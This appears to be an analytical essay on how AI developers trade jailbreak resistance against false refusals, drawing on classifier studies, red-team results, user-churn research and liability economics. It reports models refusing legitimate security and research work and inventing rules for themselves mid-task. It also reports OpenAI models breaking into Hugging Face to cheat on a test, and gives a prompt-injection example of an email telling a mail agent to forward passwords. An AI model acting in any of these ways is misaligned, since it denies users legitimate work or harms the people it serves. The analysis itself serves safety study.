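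Cui and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they changed only one thing about each model. They gave four models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that told them to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. Relative to the rise on harmful prompts, the rise on harmless ones was about three times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Mistral Large. Most of the jailbreak defences they tried also increased both kinds of refusal.

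These percentages overstate how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because the hard subset contains only prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full 80,000 prompts, which are also designed to provoke refusals. A few of the prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful. The voting models let through 16% of the prompts that experts labeled harmful, and Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the finished set is harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, where some refusals are correct.

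### Piling up safeguards

The more recent *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They included a guard model (a separate safety classifier), filters for odd-looking text, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. An automated attack optimized its prompts against the specific defences in use. Of the harmless prompts, 100 were written as counterparts to the harmful requests and 400 came from OR-Bench.

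| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeed | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% | not tested |

The guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding the other six defenses raised false refusals on the matched prompts by 57 percentage points, while the further drop in successful attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. The system prompt had the worst tradeoff. On its own, it made Vicuna refuse 86% of the OR-Bench prompts and did not measurably reduce successful attacks.

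The layers also refused more harmless prompts together than their separate results suggested. When each layer was tested alone, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Some layers change what the model reads or writes, so later layers judge altered material. A developer that measures each safeguard separately can therefore badly underestimate how often the full system will refuse its customers' harmless requests.

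The study tested an old 7-billion-parameter model with off-the-shelf defences, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic can do. It does show how a developer can end up with a bad trade by adding safeguards because they seem different, without checking what each one adds. Even the guard model looked weaker against a second attacker, which succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

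### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the pair that scores each prompt and each answer, are the best-documented attempt to lower both errors at once. Most of the work goes into the training data, which Sharma and colleagues produced in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the block list, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the allow list.
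2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for the categories on both lists.
3. Other software turned these into many variants, including translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks.
4. They trained smaller Claude models to tell the blocked material from the allowed material, and added ordinary harmless requests from contractors. The answer classifier learned to predict from a partial answer whether the whole would be harmful.

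The allow list matters as much as the block list for false refusals. The early prototype that refused 44% of traffic had a much shorter allow list. Sharma and colleagues expanded it, added more varied training data and reset the thresholds. A later version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and also let through fewer of the attacks that people had devised against the prototype. Resetting the thresholds alone would have reduced one error and raised the other, so the tradeoff between them must have improved. The comparison somewhat overstates the later version's resistance, though, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

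The best-known results come from a third version, which covers only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but the increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

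In one contest, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate, and none found a universal jailbreak. The version with the 0.38-point increase had faced only automated tests. Then, in February 2025, a week-long public demonstration let people try to make an updated system answer eight chemical-weapons questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

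Classifiers that were larger or trained on more data caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false refusals. A developer can therefore spend money on computation instead of accepting more missed attacks or false refusals. But the 23.7% compute overhead was large, and reducing it was one of the main aims of the next version.

### The 2026 classifiers

The newer system uses Claude's activations, the large set of internal numbers the model computes for each token as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway.

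A probe that reacted to single words would cause far too many refusals. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one alarming word in a harmless answer has little effect. In use, a running average has the same effect. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless openings of answers that later turn dangerous, and it would then flag many good answers that start the same way.

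The probe screens all traffic, and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks what it flags. The final score for a flagged exchange weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system scores requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% more computation.

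The red team spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the system. It found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight weapons questions. No attack did this on all eight, so by this test there was no universal jailbreak.

The new system is probably more robust than the 2025 design, and it costs far less to run, but finding one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't prove that it is several times more robust. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own build of the 2025 design, and red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four. If discoveries occur at random, a system no better than the old one would still have about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The tests also differed, since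 Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak in a fixed number of hours depends partly on who they are, which is another reason for caution. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version with two ordinary classifiers and no probe, but experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

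A probe that works well on recorded attacks may work much less well once attackers adapt to it, although Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one of their probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the prompts that the attacker had optimized. Their attacker could check each candidate prompt against the probe, which an ordinary Claude customer can't do. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer of a much stronger model and has a second classifier behind it.

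### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. However, the 2026 paper's comparison of systems lists the "last generation" at 0.073% rather than 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, but their methods explain most of the difference.

| | The 0.38 figure | The 0.073 figure |
|---|---|---|
| System | The 2025 classifiers | A later rebuild of the same design |
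| Quantity | Increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers | Share of traffic refused by the system |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | First week of live traffic |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Threshold limits | Up to 5% of single-question WildChat prompts | 0.1% of WildChat |

Different thresholds are probably the main reason the newer figure is lower. Sharma and colleagues set theirs to allow far more false refusals on WildChat than the rebuilt version did. Counting by conversation also gives a higher rate than counting by query. The wider range of subjects should have raised the newer figure, but evidently not by enough to matter. And a rise of 19 conversations in 5,000 is a noisy estimate.

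Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in the rebuilt system to 0.050% in the new one. The new system refuses more than the intermediate version without a probe, which refused 0.036%. So the progress since 2025 is mostly that the system needs less computation and is probably more robust, and the improvement for customers is smaller than the 87% suggests.

The two versions of the old design also show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The rebuilt system refused 0.073%, and four attacks got it to answer every question with half the detail of an unprotected model. The people who found those attacks reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The underlying models, training data and questions also differed, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.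 But the comparison suggests that a developer using the 2025 design had to choose between a usable product and a very robust one.

### Partial answers

If OpenAI's safe completions work as intended, they reduce both errors, because an honest user still learns something and an attacker who gets past the other safeguards gets less. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on both errors, but Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so it is unclear how much safe completions contributed.

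Most over-refusal tests are badly suited to partial answers. For the full OR-Bench set, Cui and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, a method that closely matched GPT-4's judgments on samples from two models of the time. They also concede that refusal is "a false binary". An answer that omits the one detail a toxicologist needed may count as a success, so the measured rate of false refusals could fall without an equal gain in usefulness. To measure usefulness, someone would have to grade the answers to harmless prompts, much as researchers already grade the answers to harmful ones.

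### Whose requests, and about what

Both generations of Anthropic's classifiers were built to catch questions about weapons of mass destruction, a tiny part of what people ask a chatbot. The 2025 system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points when it covered only chemical weapons, and had a refusal rate of about 1.74% when it was widened to all four kinds. Computer security should be harder still, because attackers and defenders often want the same thing. A rate of 0.05% for weapons questions doesn't predict how often a model would refuse when Moussouris asks it to check some code.

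It also matters here that refusals cluster by subject. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would be 5% for those queries. The real concentration is presumably lower, but a biologist choosing between Claude and a rival needs the figure for biology.

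Artificial test sets have the opposite problem, since they contain almost only difficult cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same setting, it added about 9 points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts and 18 points on the matched harmless prompts. All three figures are correct, so a critic who quotes the 18 points and a developer who quotes the 1% may not disagree about any fact.

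Some of the refused requests behind the 0.05% were presumably real attacks, since the paper defines the rate as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Attacks are rare, so the gap between the two rates may be small, but with only five refusals per 10,000 queries, even a few attackers could make a difference.

### What counts as a successful attack

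Measurements of successful jailbreaks are less reliable than measurements of false refusals. Deciding whether an attack worked requires judging whether the answer would really help, and in large tests a program usually makes that judgment. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models and judged the results in three ways. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The rate for the same attack was 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes, the attacked model had only repeated the request in English.

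The choice of judge affected both the attacks' success rates and their ranking. The attack that ranked first under keyword matching came last under the model judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate was 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with the model judge. A developer could therefore more than halve its reported success rate by switching from keyword matching to either of the other judges.

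Better judges exist, but they still make too many mistakes to measure jailbreak success rates on well-defended systems. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 answers. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed successes and false alarms, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The lowest scorer fell to 69.6% on a second set that left out plain refusals. The best judge still misclassified 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. That error rate is low enough to distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works a tenth of the time. It is far too high to distinguish a true success rate of 1% from one of 2%, unless nearly all the failures were plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

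Automated graders can also undercount successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person label 618 of their answers without seeing the automated verdicts. That person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated graders counted 402. The researchers had deliberately chosen many of the hardest cases, so the gap would be smaller across all their data. Their main grader also gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical requests.

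Anthropic's tests use different definitions of a successful jailbreak. The 4.4% success rate counts only answers that cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer and meet other conditions. The human contests required half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues found that contestants often scored points with long, technical answers that were less useful than they looked, so the contest results overstate the danger. The automated test can understate it, because it counted an attack as blocked if the classifier stopped the answer at any point. In about 1.2% of attempts, the user would already have seen something harmful by then.

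A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with the first and to 32% with the second. Someone who needs correct instructions for every step of building a weapon would gain much less from the second jailbreak than from the first, but both count equally in a simple success rate.

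### Measuring the slope

None of these studies measures how much more protection a developer gets from a small further increase in false refusals, which is the number a developer needs to apply the expected-cost rule. They compare a model with and without classifiers, or one generation with another. A developer that already has a good classifier needs to know the effect of lowering its threshold slightly.

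Half of that measurement would take few resources. In a shadow deployment, the developer can save the score of every real request and later calculate how many it would have refused at any threshold. Specialists would then label a sample of the flagged requests, so that real attacks don't count as false refusals. The developer should break the results down by subject, with separate rates for biologists, chemists and security researchers, and by session as well as by query.

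Measuring jailbreak resistance takes much more work than measuring false refusals, because rerunning old attacks wouldn't show how people would adapt to a stricter system. The developer would have to run the same model and classifier at three or four thresholds and give equally skilled teams the same questions, tools and time against each. Human experts would check the answers that the automated judge marked as successful, along with a sample of those it rejected. At the rate of the 2026 system, 2 million attempts would turn up only about ten high-risk vulnerabilities, so the hours needed to find a working attack may be a more practical measure than the number found.

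Plotting those hours against the refusal rate for working scientists would show how the two change together in one domain. If a stricter threshold added weeks to the search and refused another two biology questions in 10,000, the engineers would have a strong case that jailbreak resistance and helpfulness conflict little in biology. If it added only an afternoon and refused another two in 100, the developer would face the choice that Moussouris describes. The same experiment on computer security could easily give a different result, so a developer would need both results before setting one policy for all its customers.

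## Do refusals lose customers?

The worry that competition weakens safeguards depends on three claims: users dislike refusals, some leave as a result, and developers loosen their limits to keep customers. The evidence for the first is strong. Researchers have tested the second only within single conversations, and the third seems true of some subjects but not of weapons.

### How much users dislike refusals

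The largest study, Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that labeled the rest. The labels distinguish ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation, such as having no access to current gold prices.

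| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4% of the time, and technical refusals beat them 13% of the time. Users didn't seem to mind a warning if an answer came with it.

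These votes probably overstate how much a refusal annoys a paying customer, who doesn't see a rival's answer on the same screen. Some also came from people who wanted something harmful, whom a developer should be willing to disappoint. But Pasch found that users judged refusals less harshly when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, so the penalty for refusing a harmless request may be larger than average.

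The wording of a refusal greatly affects how users react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight answers each. For each question, participants imagined a harmless or malicious motive and then saw one of five responses: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that pointed to a safer topic, or a vague answer that left out anything usable without saying so. They rated their satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again, among other things. Flat refusals received the worst ratings. Vague answers lowered the positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the imagined motive hardly affected the ratings.

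The vague answer did well partly because it hid the refusal. The closest open version in the experiment, which declined and suggested general resources, scored worse. But participants were playing a role and had no task to finish. A customer who needs the missing detail may eventually notice and feel deceived. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when it reversed hidden limits that AI researchers had called "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

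Another experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), examined refusals in which a model says it can't answer. Participants were less satisfied with these refusals than with hallucinations, false answers presented as true. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. But seeing refusals didn't significantly change how participants rated the other answers. If the same holds for safety refusals, people may dislike a refusal without thinking much less of the product.

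### Refusals that block legitimate work

A refusal matters more when someone is trying to get a job done. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 6.6%.

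The models most often refused the tasks that most resemble attacking. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways into it) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

Students who told the model they were authorized were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6%. They may have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without the claim. The refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Yet the hacker in Lawfare's account got what he wanted from newer models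 by repeating that he had permission, so an unverified claim seems to be a poor reason for a model to either refuse or comply.

The 12.2% includes vague, generic answers as well as outright refusals, so the rate of outright refusals was lower. The researchers used text patterns to find both. Counting the generic answers seems reasonable, because they are of little use to someone whose server is under attack.

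Hugging Face had the same trouble during the July 2026 break-in. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Because commercial models refused requests, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Hugging Face later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026).

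Hugging Face used AI agents to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

Refusals clearly lost a developer some business in this case, since the work went to a competitor's model. The case is weaker evidence that customers leave for good, because Hugging Face moved one urgent job and didn't say it had cancelled anything. It also had another reason to prefer a local model, which kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own systems. Most companies couldn't have done the same, because they don't have the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice. A hospital in the same position might have had to continue with Claude or do the analysis by hand.

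### From dislike to leaving

The best evidence on whether refusals make users leave comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Kireyev uses the randomness in how models write to compare users who sent the same request but got different responses. Comparing all users who got a refusal with all who got an answer would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages whatever the model does. In one example, two users sent Vicuna-13b, an open model, the same request for a violent speech in the style of a gangster. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who kept talking.

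Let T = 1 if the model refuses the first request and T = 0 if it doesn't, and let Y = 1 if the user then sends another message. Kireyev estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and Y(0) is what the same user would do without one. This is the average effect of refusing on the conversations in which the model did refuse. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one user, so Kireyev compares conversations whose prompts have similar wording and similar danger scores. He also uses a statistical model to adjust for the prompts across the whole sample.

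He applied this to two public collections of chatbot conversations. Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, another open model, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

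The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, 17.4 points. A version from that November dropped 13.4 points, and one from January 2024 dropped 9.8. The drop also depended on who was using the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts, perhaps because people who often send risky prompts are used to refusals.

Whether a user sends another message is an unreliable measure of loyalty, because it counts frustrated users who keep trying as staying and satisfied users who stop as leaving. In one sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the opposite. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

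The method would also fail if something Kireyev didn't measure affected both the refusal and what the user did next. In six of the 13 samples, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn it in the other seven. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research sites, and many could leave without giving up a subscription or rebuilding software.

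Even so, the estimates give a rough sense of scale. In the invented example of a service with 10 million requests a day, the looser threshold blocked about 5,000 harmless requests. If each was the first in its conversation and had an effect in Kireyev's range, about 145 to 870 more conversations would end early each day. At the stricter threshold, with 38,000 blocked requests, it would be about 1,100 to 6,600. To estimate lost customers, a developer would still need to know how many of those people came back.

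Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange. To tell whether such failures drive customers away, we would also need to know how many customers had the same kind of failure and stayed.

Some users may also send their risky requests to one model and everything else to another. Kireyev and Vitorino used votes from LMArena, Chatbot Arena's successor, to model how people choose between AI models in *User preferences for large language model refusals* (2025). They found that proprietary models have stricter moderation but still hold larger market shares because their answers are better, while weaker open models compete mainly for the risky prompts. In their model, imposing the same moderation policy on everyone could increase market concentration in favor of the proprietary developers. This supports FAR.AI's view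 that a common floor would remove a competitive penalty, but it also supports the suspicion that large developers would gain from that floor. However, the model was fitted to votes, and the voters didn't have to move their work or cancel a contract to choose a different model.

People who describe leaving a chatbot, or considering it, usually give several reasons. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a columnist for Android Authority, wrote that Claude increasingly mistook his questions for something nefarious. But he had been considering Google's Gemini because it was better value, and he had stayed with Claude because of how it handled long conversations. If he switches, his answer to a survey that allows only one reason for leaving will be misleading.

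### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, because it blocks unusually widely and has grown very quickly. In April, Fortune (2026) put its annualized revenue at $30 billion, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, SC Media reports that complaints about false refusals in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had risen sharply since October 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. There were more than 30 in April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with stricter safeguards. Some of the blocked requests involved ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity.

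This growth makes it hard to believe that refusals drive away most customers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. If refusals had cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue, it would have reached about $31.6 billion without them, and nobody could tell that from the $30 billion figure. The rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, since a company with three times the business should expect more of them even if its refusal rate stays the same.

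Much of the growth came from Claude Code, and most programmers seldom ask about pathogens or exploits. Anthropic's strictest blocks could therefore be intolerable to virologists yet barely affect its revenue. Some businesses may even prefer a cautious supplier, so a reputation for caution could attract some customers even as refusals lose others.

Customers who left that spring might have had reasons other than refusals. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier in April that heavy users were angry about a decline in Claude's performance, apparently after Anthropic reduced the model's default effort on each task. Users also complained about what they saw as hidden price increases. The $30 billion figure also predates Fable 5 and its much wider safety margin. Later revenue would reflect other changes too, including the 30-day data retention that some business customers disliked.

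### Measuring lost customers

No developer appears to have published data on how many customers cancel, or reduce their spending, because of refusals. Kireyev says that even the negative effect of refusals within a conversation had not previously been measured for any model in commercial use. Developers could find out by experiment, but he points out that testing a refusal policy normally means answering some risky requests on purpose. Companies that build products on someone else's model can't run the test, because they don't control when the model refuses.

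A developer could test whether refusals lose customers by randomly giving some accounts a narrow safety margin and others a wide one, while keeping the model, the price and the limits on clearly harmful requests the same. This would avoid most of the danger, because the experiment would only affect requests the developer already believes are probably harmless. All users at one company should get the same setting, or colleagues would tell each other about the differences. After three or six months, the developer would compare the two groups' cancellations and spending.

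The developer should also record which accounts in the narrow-margin group made requests that the wide margin would have blocked. Otherwise, the many customers who never come near the margin will dilute any effect. Suppose 5% of customers who make such requests cancel in a quarter with the narrow margin, and 6% with the wide one. A conventional test would need about 8,000 of these customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they make up 1% of all accounts, each group needs about 800,000 accounts. Without the records, the developer would have to detect a difference of 0.01 percentage points among all customers, which would take more than 70 million accounts per group.

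A rougher version of the experiment needs no random assignment. When a developer updates a classifier and changes nothing else, it can run the new classifier on old traffic to find the customers the update would have affected, then check whether they leave faster than similar customers. In either experiment, it would help to ask customers who leave whether they switched to an equally strict rival or to a model with fewer safeguards.

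### Do developers loosen in response?

Developers have advertised fewer refusals. When xAI launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other systems reject. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to do so. Claude 2.1 had refused nearly all of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench. In April 2024, Meta said it had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. In Kireyev's data, the earlier Llama-2-13b-chat had refused 68% of the prompts he classed as risky, using a low threshold for "risky".

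In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many other users. He also announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults.

These announcements suggest that the companies thought refusals were bad for business, or at least that fewer refusals would attract customers. They don't show that any company accepted more jailbreaks, because better training can reduce false refusals without letting more attacks through. The OR-Bench results suggest that OpenAI loosened GPT-3.5 Turbo but Google tightened Gemini, so competition evidently didn't push every developer in the same direction.

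A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what users are complaining about. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he built a tool that sends such work to other models, including OpenAI's Astra. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a system for estimating IQ. Some Reddit users suspected that Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors.

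Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He blamed some of the reports on "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which summarizes TechCrunch's coverage, he said this also happened with Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work. He suggested asking Claude to review its rules and remove any unnecessary ones. Anthropic was working on a fix for future models, but Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no date.

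Arbus also said Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. A user who gets poor code might therefore be seeing an ordinary mistake, a rule Claude invented or a limit Anthropic intended. Asking Claude which it was doesn't help much because, as Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig pointed out, a model will almost always apologize after a bad session, even if its decision was right. According to Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?*, he also thought some specialists had lost trust in Anthropic, though partly because of doubts about the models' reliability and possible ideological bias.

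If Arbus is right about overcaution, Anthropic should be able to reduce it easily. The problem arises in the model's behavior over a long task, so fixing it wouldn't require changing the threshold of the company's weapons classifiers. His reply is evidence that developers respond to complaints, but not that complaints make them tolerate more jailbreaks.

The same is true of most of the earlier marketing. Grok's spicy answers and OpenAI's erotica concern taste and offence, and a developer can allow both while remaining strict about nerve agents. Anthropic advertised fewer refusals in 2024, added weapons classifiers in 2025 and widened its cyber margin in 2026. If competition has weakened protection against catastrophic misuse, it has probably done so less visibly, by discouraging developers from adding strong safeguards. Fear of losing customers might explain the weak defences that FAR.AI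 found at two developers, but so might the expense of building good classifiers, or the developers' expectation that most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on others.

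## Who pays when a jailbreak succeeds?

If someone uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The developer loses money only if somebody traces the attack to its model and then sues the developer, fines it or stops buying from it. The developer's own losses (the private cost) can therefore be much smaller than everyone's losses combined (the social cost).

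### Adding the developer's share to the rule

Let h be the share of the harm from a missed attack that the developer expects to bear. The cost of a false refusal is also split, because the customer loses time or worse while the developer loses only some of that customer's business. Let g be the developer's share of that cost. If A and B now count everyone's losses, a self-interested developer tightens its threshold when

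h × M × ΔD × A > g × (N − M) × ΔF × B.

If a developer bears the same share of the harm from jailbreaks (h) as of the losses from false refusals (g), it makes the same choice as someone who cared about everybody's losses. It tolerates too many jailbreaks if h is smaller than g, and refuses too much if h is larger. The economic case for a common floor assumes that h is smaller. That is probably right for weapons, but g can be small too, because a developer that refuses to help a security team during an attack leaves someone else with large losses.

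In the earlier invented example, a false refusal cost one dollar, and the stricter threshold was worthwhile if the average missed attack did more than $8,250 of harm. Suppose the developer bears the full dollar but only 10% of the harm, perhaps because investigators trace half of all attacks to a model and courts make the developer pay in a fifth of those cases. It will then adopt the stricter threshold only if the average missed attack does more than $82,500 of harm. If the average harm falls between the two figures, the company will keep the looser threshold even though the public would be better off with the stricter one. In principle, punitive damages could correct this by making the developer pay several times the harm in the few cases it loses.

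### Harm larger than the company

Lawsuits deter much less once the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. Liability for $100,000 is no worse for that person than liability for $30,000, since either would take everything they own.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes

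x + p(x) × L.

A firm that has assets W smaller than L and cares only about its average result minimizes x + p(x) × W instead. It therefore takes too little care, or none if W is small enough.

In this example with invented numbers, a developer worth $50 billion sells a model that, if jailbroken, could help someone do $1 trillion of damage. At the current threshold, the chance of such damage is 2 in 10,000 a year. A stricter threshold would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and cost the developer $20 million a year in lost business. It would save the public an average of $100 million a year, five times what it costs. But it would save the developer an average of only $5 million a year, because the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth. The developer would have to be worth more than $200 billion for the stricter threshold to save it more than it costs.

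This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that a negligence rule leads firms to take care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, because taking enough care removes their liability. If courts required the stricter threshold here, tightening would become worthwhile once the developer was worth $100 billion, half as much as before. Courts would have to know how much jailbreak resistance to require. A common floor like FAR.AI's could serve as the standard, but liability would then give developers little reason to exceed it.

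Firms in this position have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would go towards damage that the person couldn't have paid for. A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but to weaken them otherwise.

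An insurer would therefore have to test a developer's safeguards by attacking them, and raise the premium when they got weaker. One test a year wouldn't be enough, because a developer can change a classifier's threshold overnight. Developers rarely publish their insurance terms, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any insurer does this. Like the developer, an insurer probably couldn't pay a trillion-dollar claim.

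Shavell also considers direct safety rules. If a firm must comply before it can operate, these rules work even when it has few assets, but only as well as the regulator can judge which precautions to require.

### When the customer is the victim

Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, distributes the harm differently. An attacker might email a company whose AI agent sorts its mail, telling the agent to forward the company's passwords. If the agent obeys, the company is the main victim. The company also suffers if the agent is so suspicious that it ignores genuine instructions. Because the buyer bears most of the harm from both errors, it will pay more for an agent that makes fewer of them.

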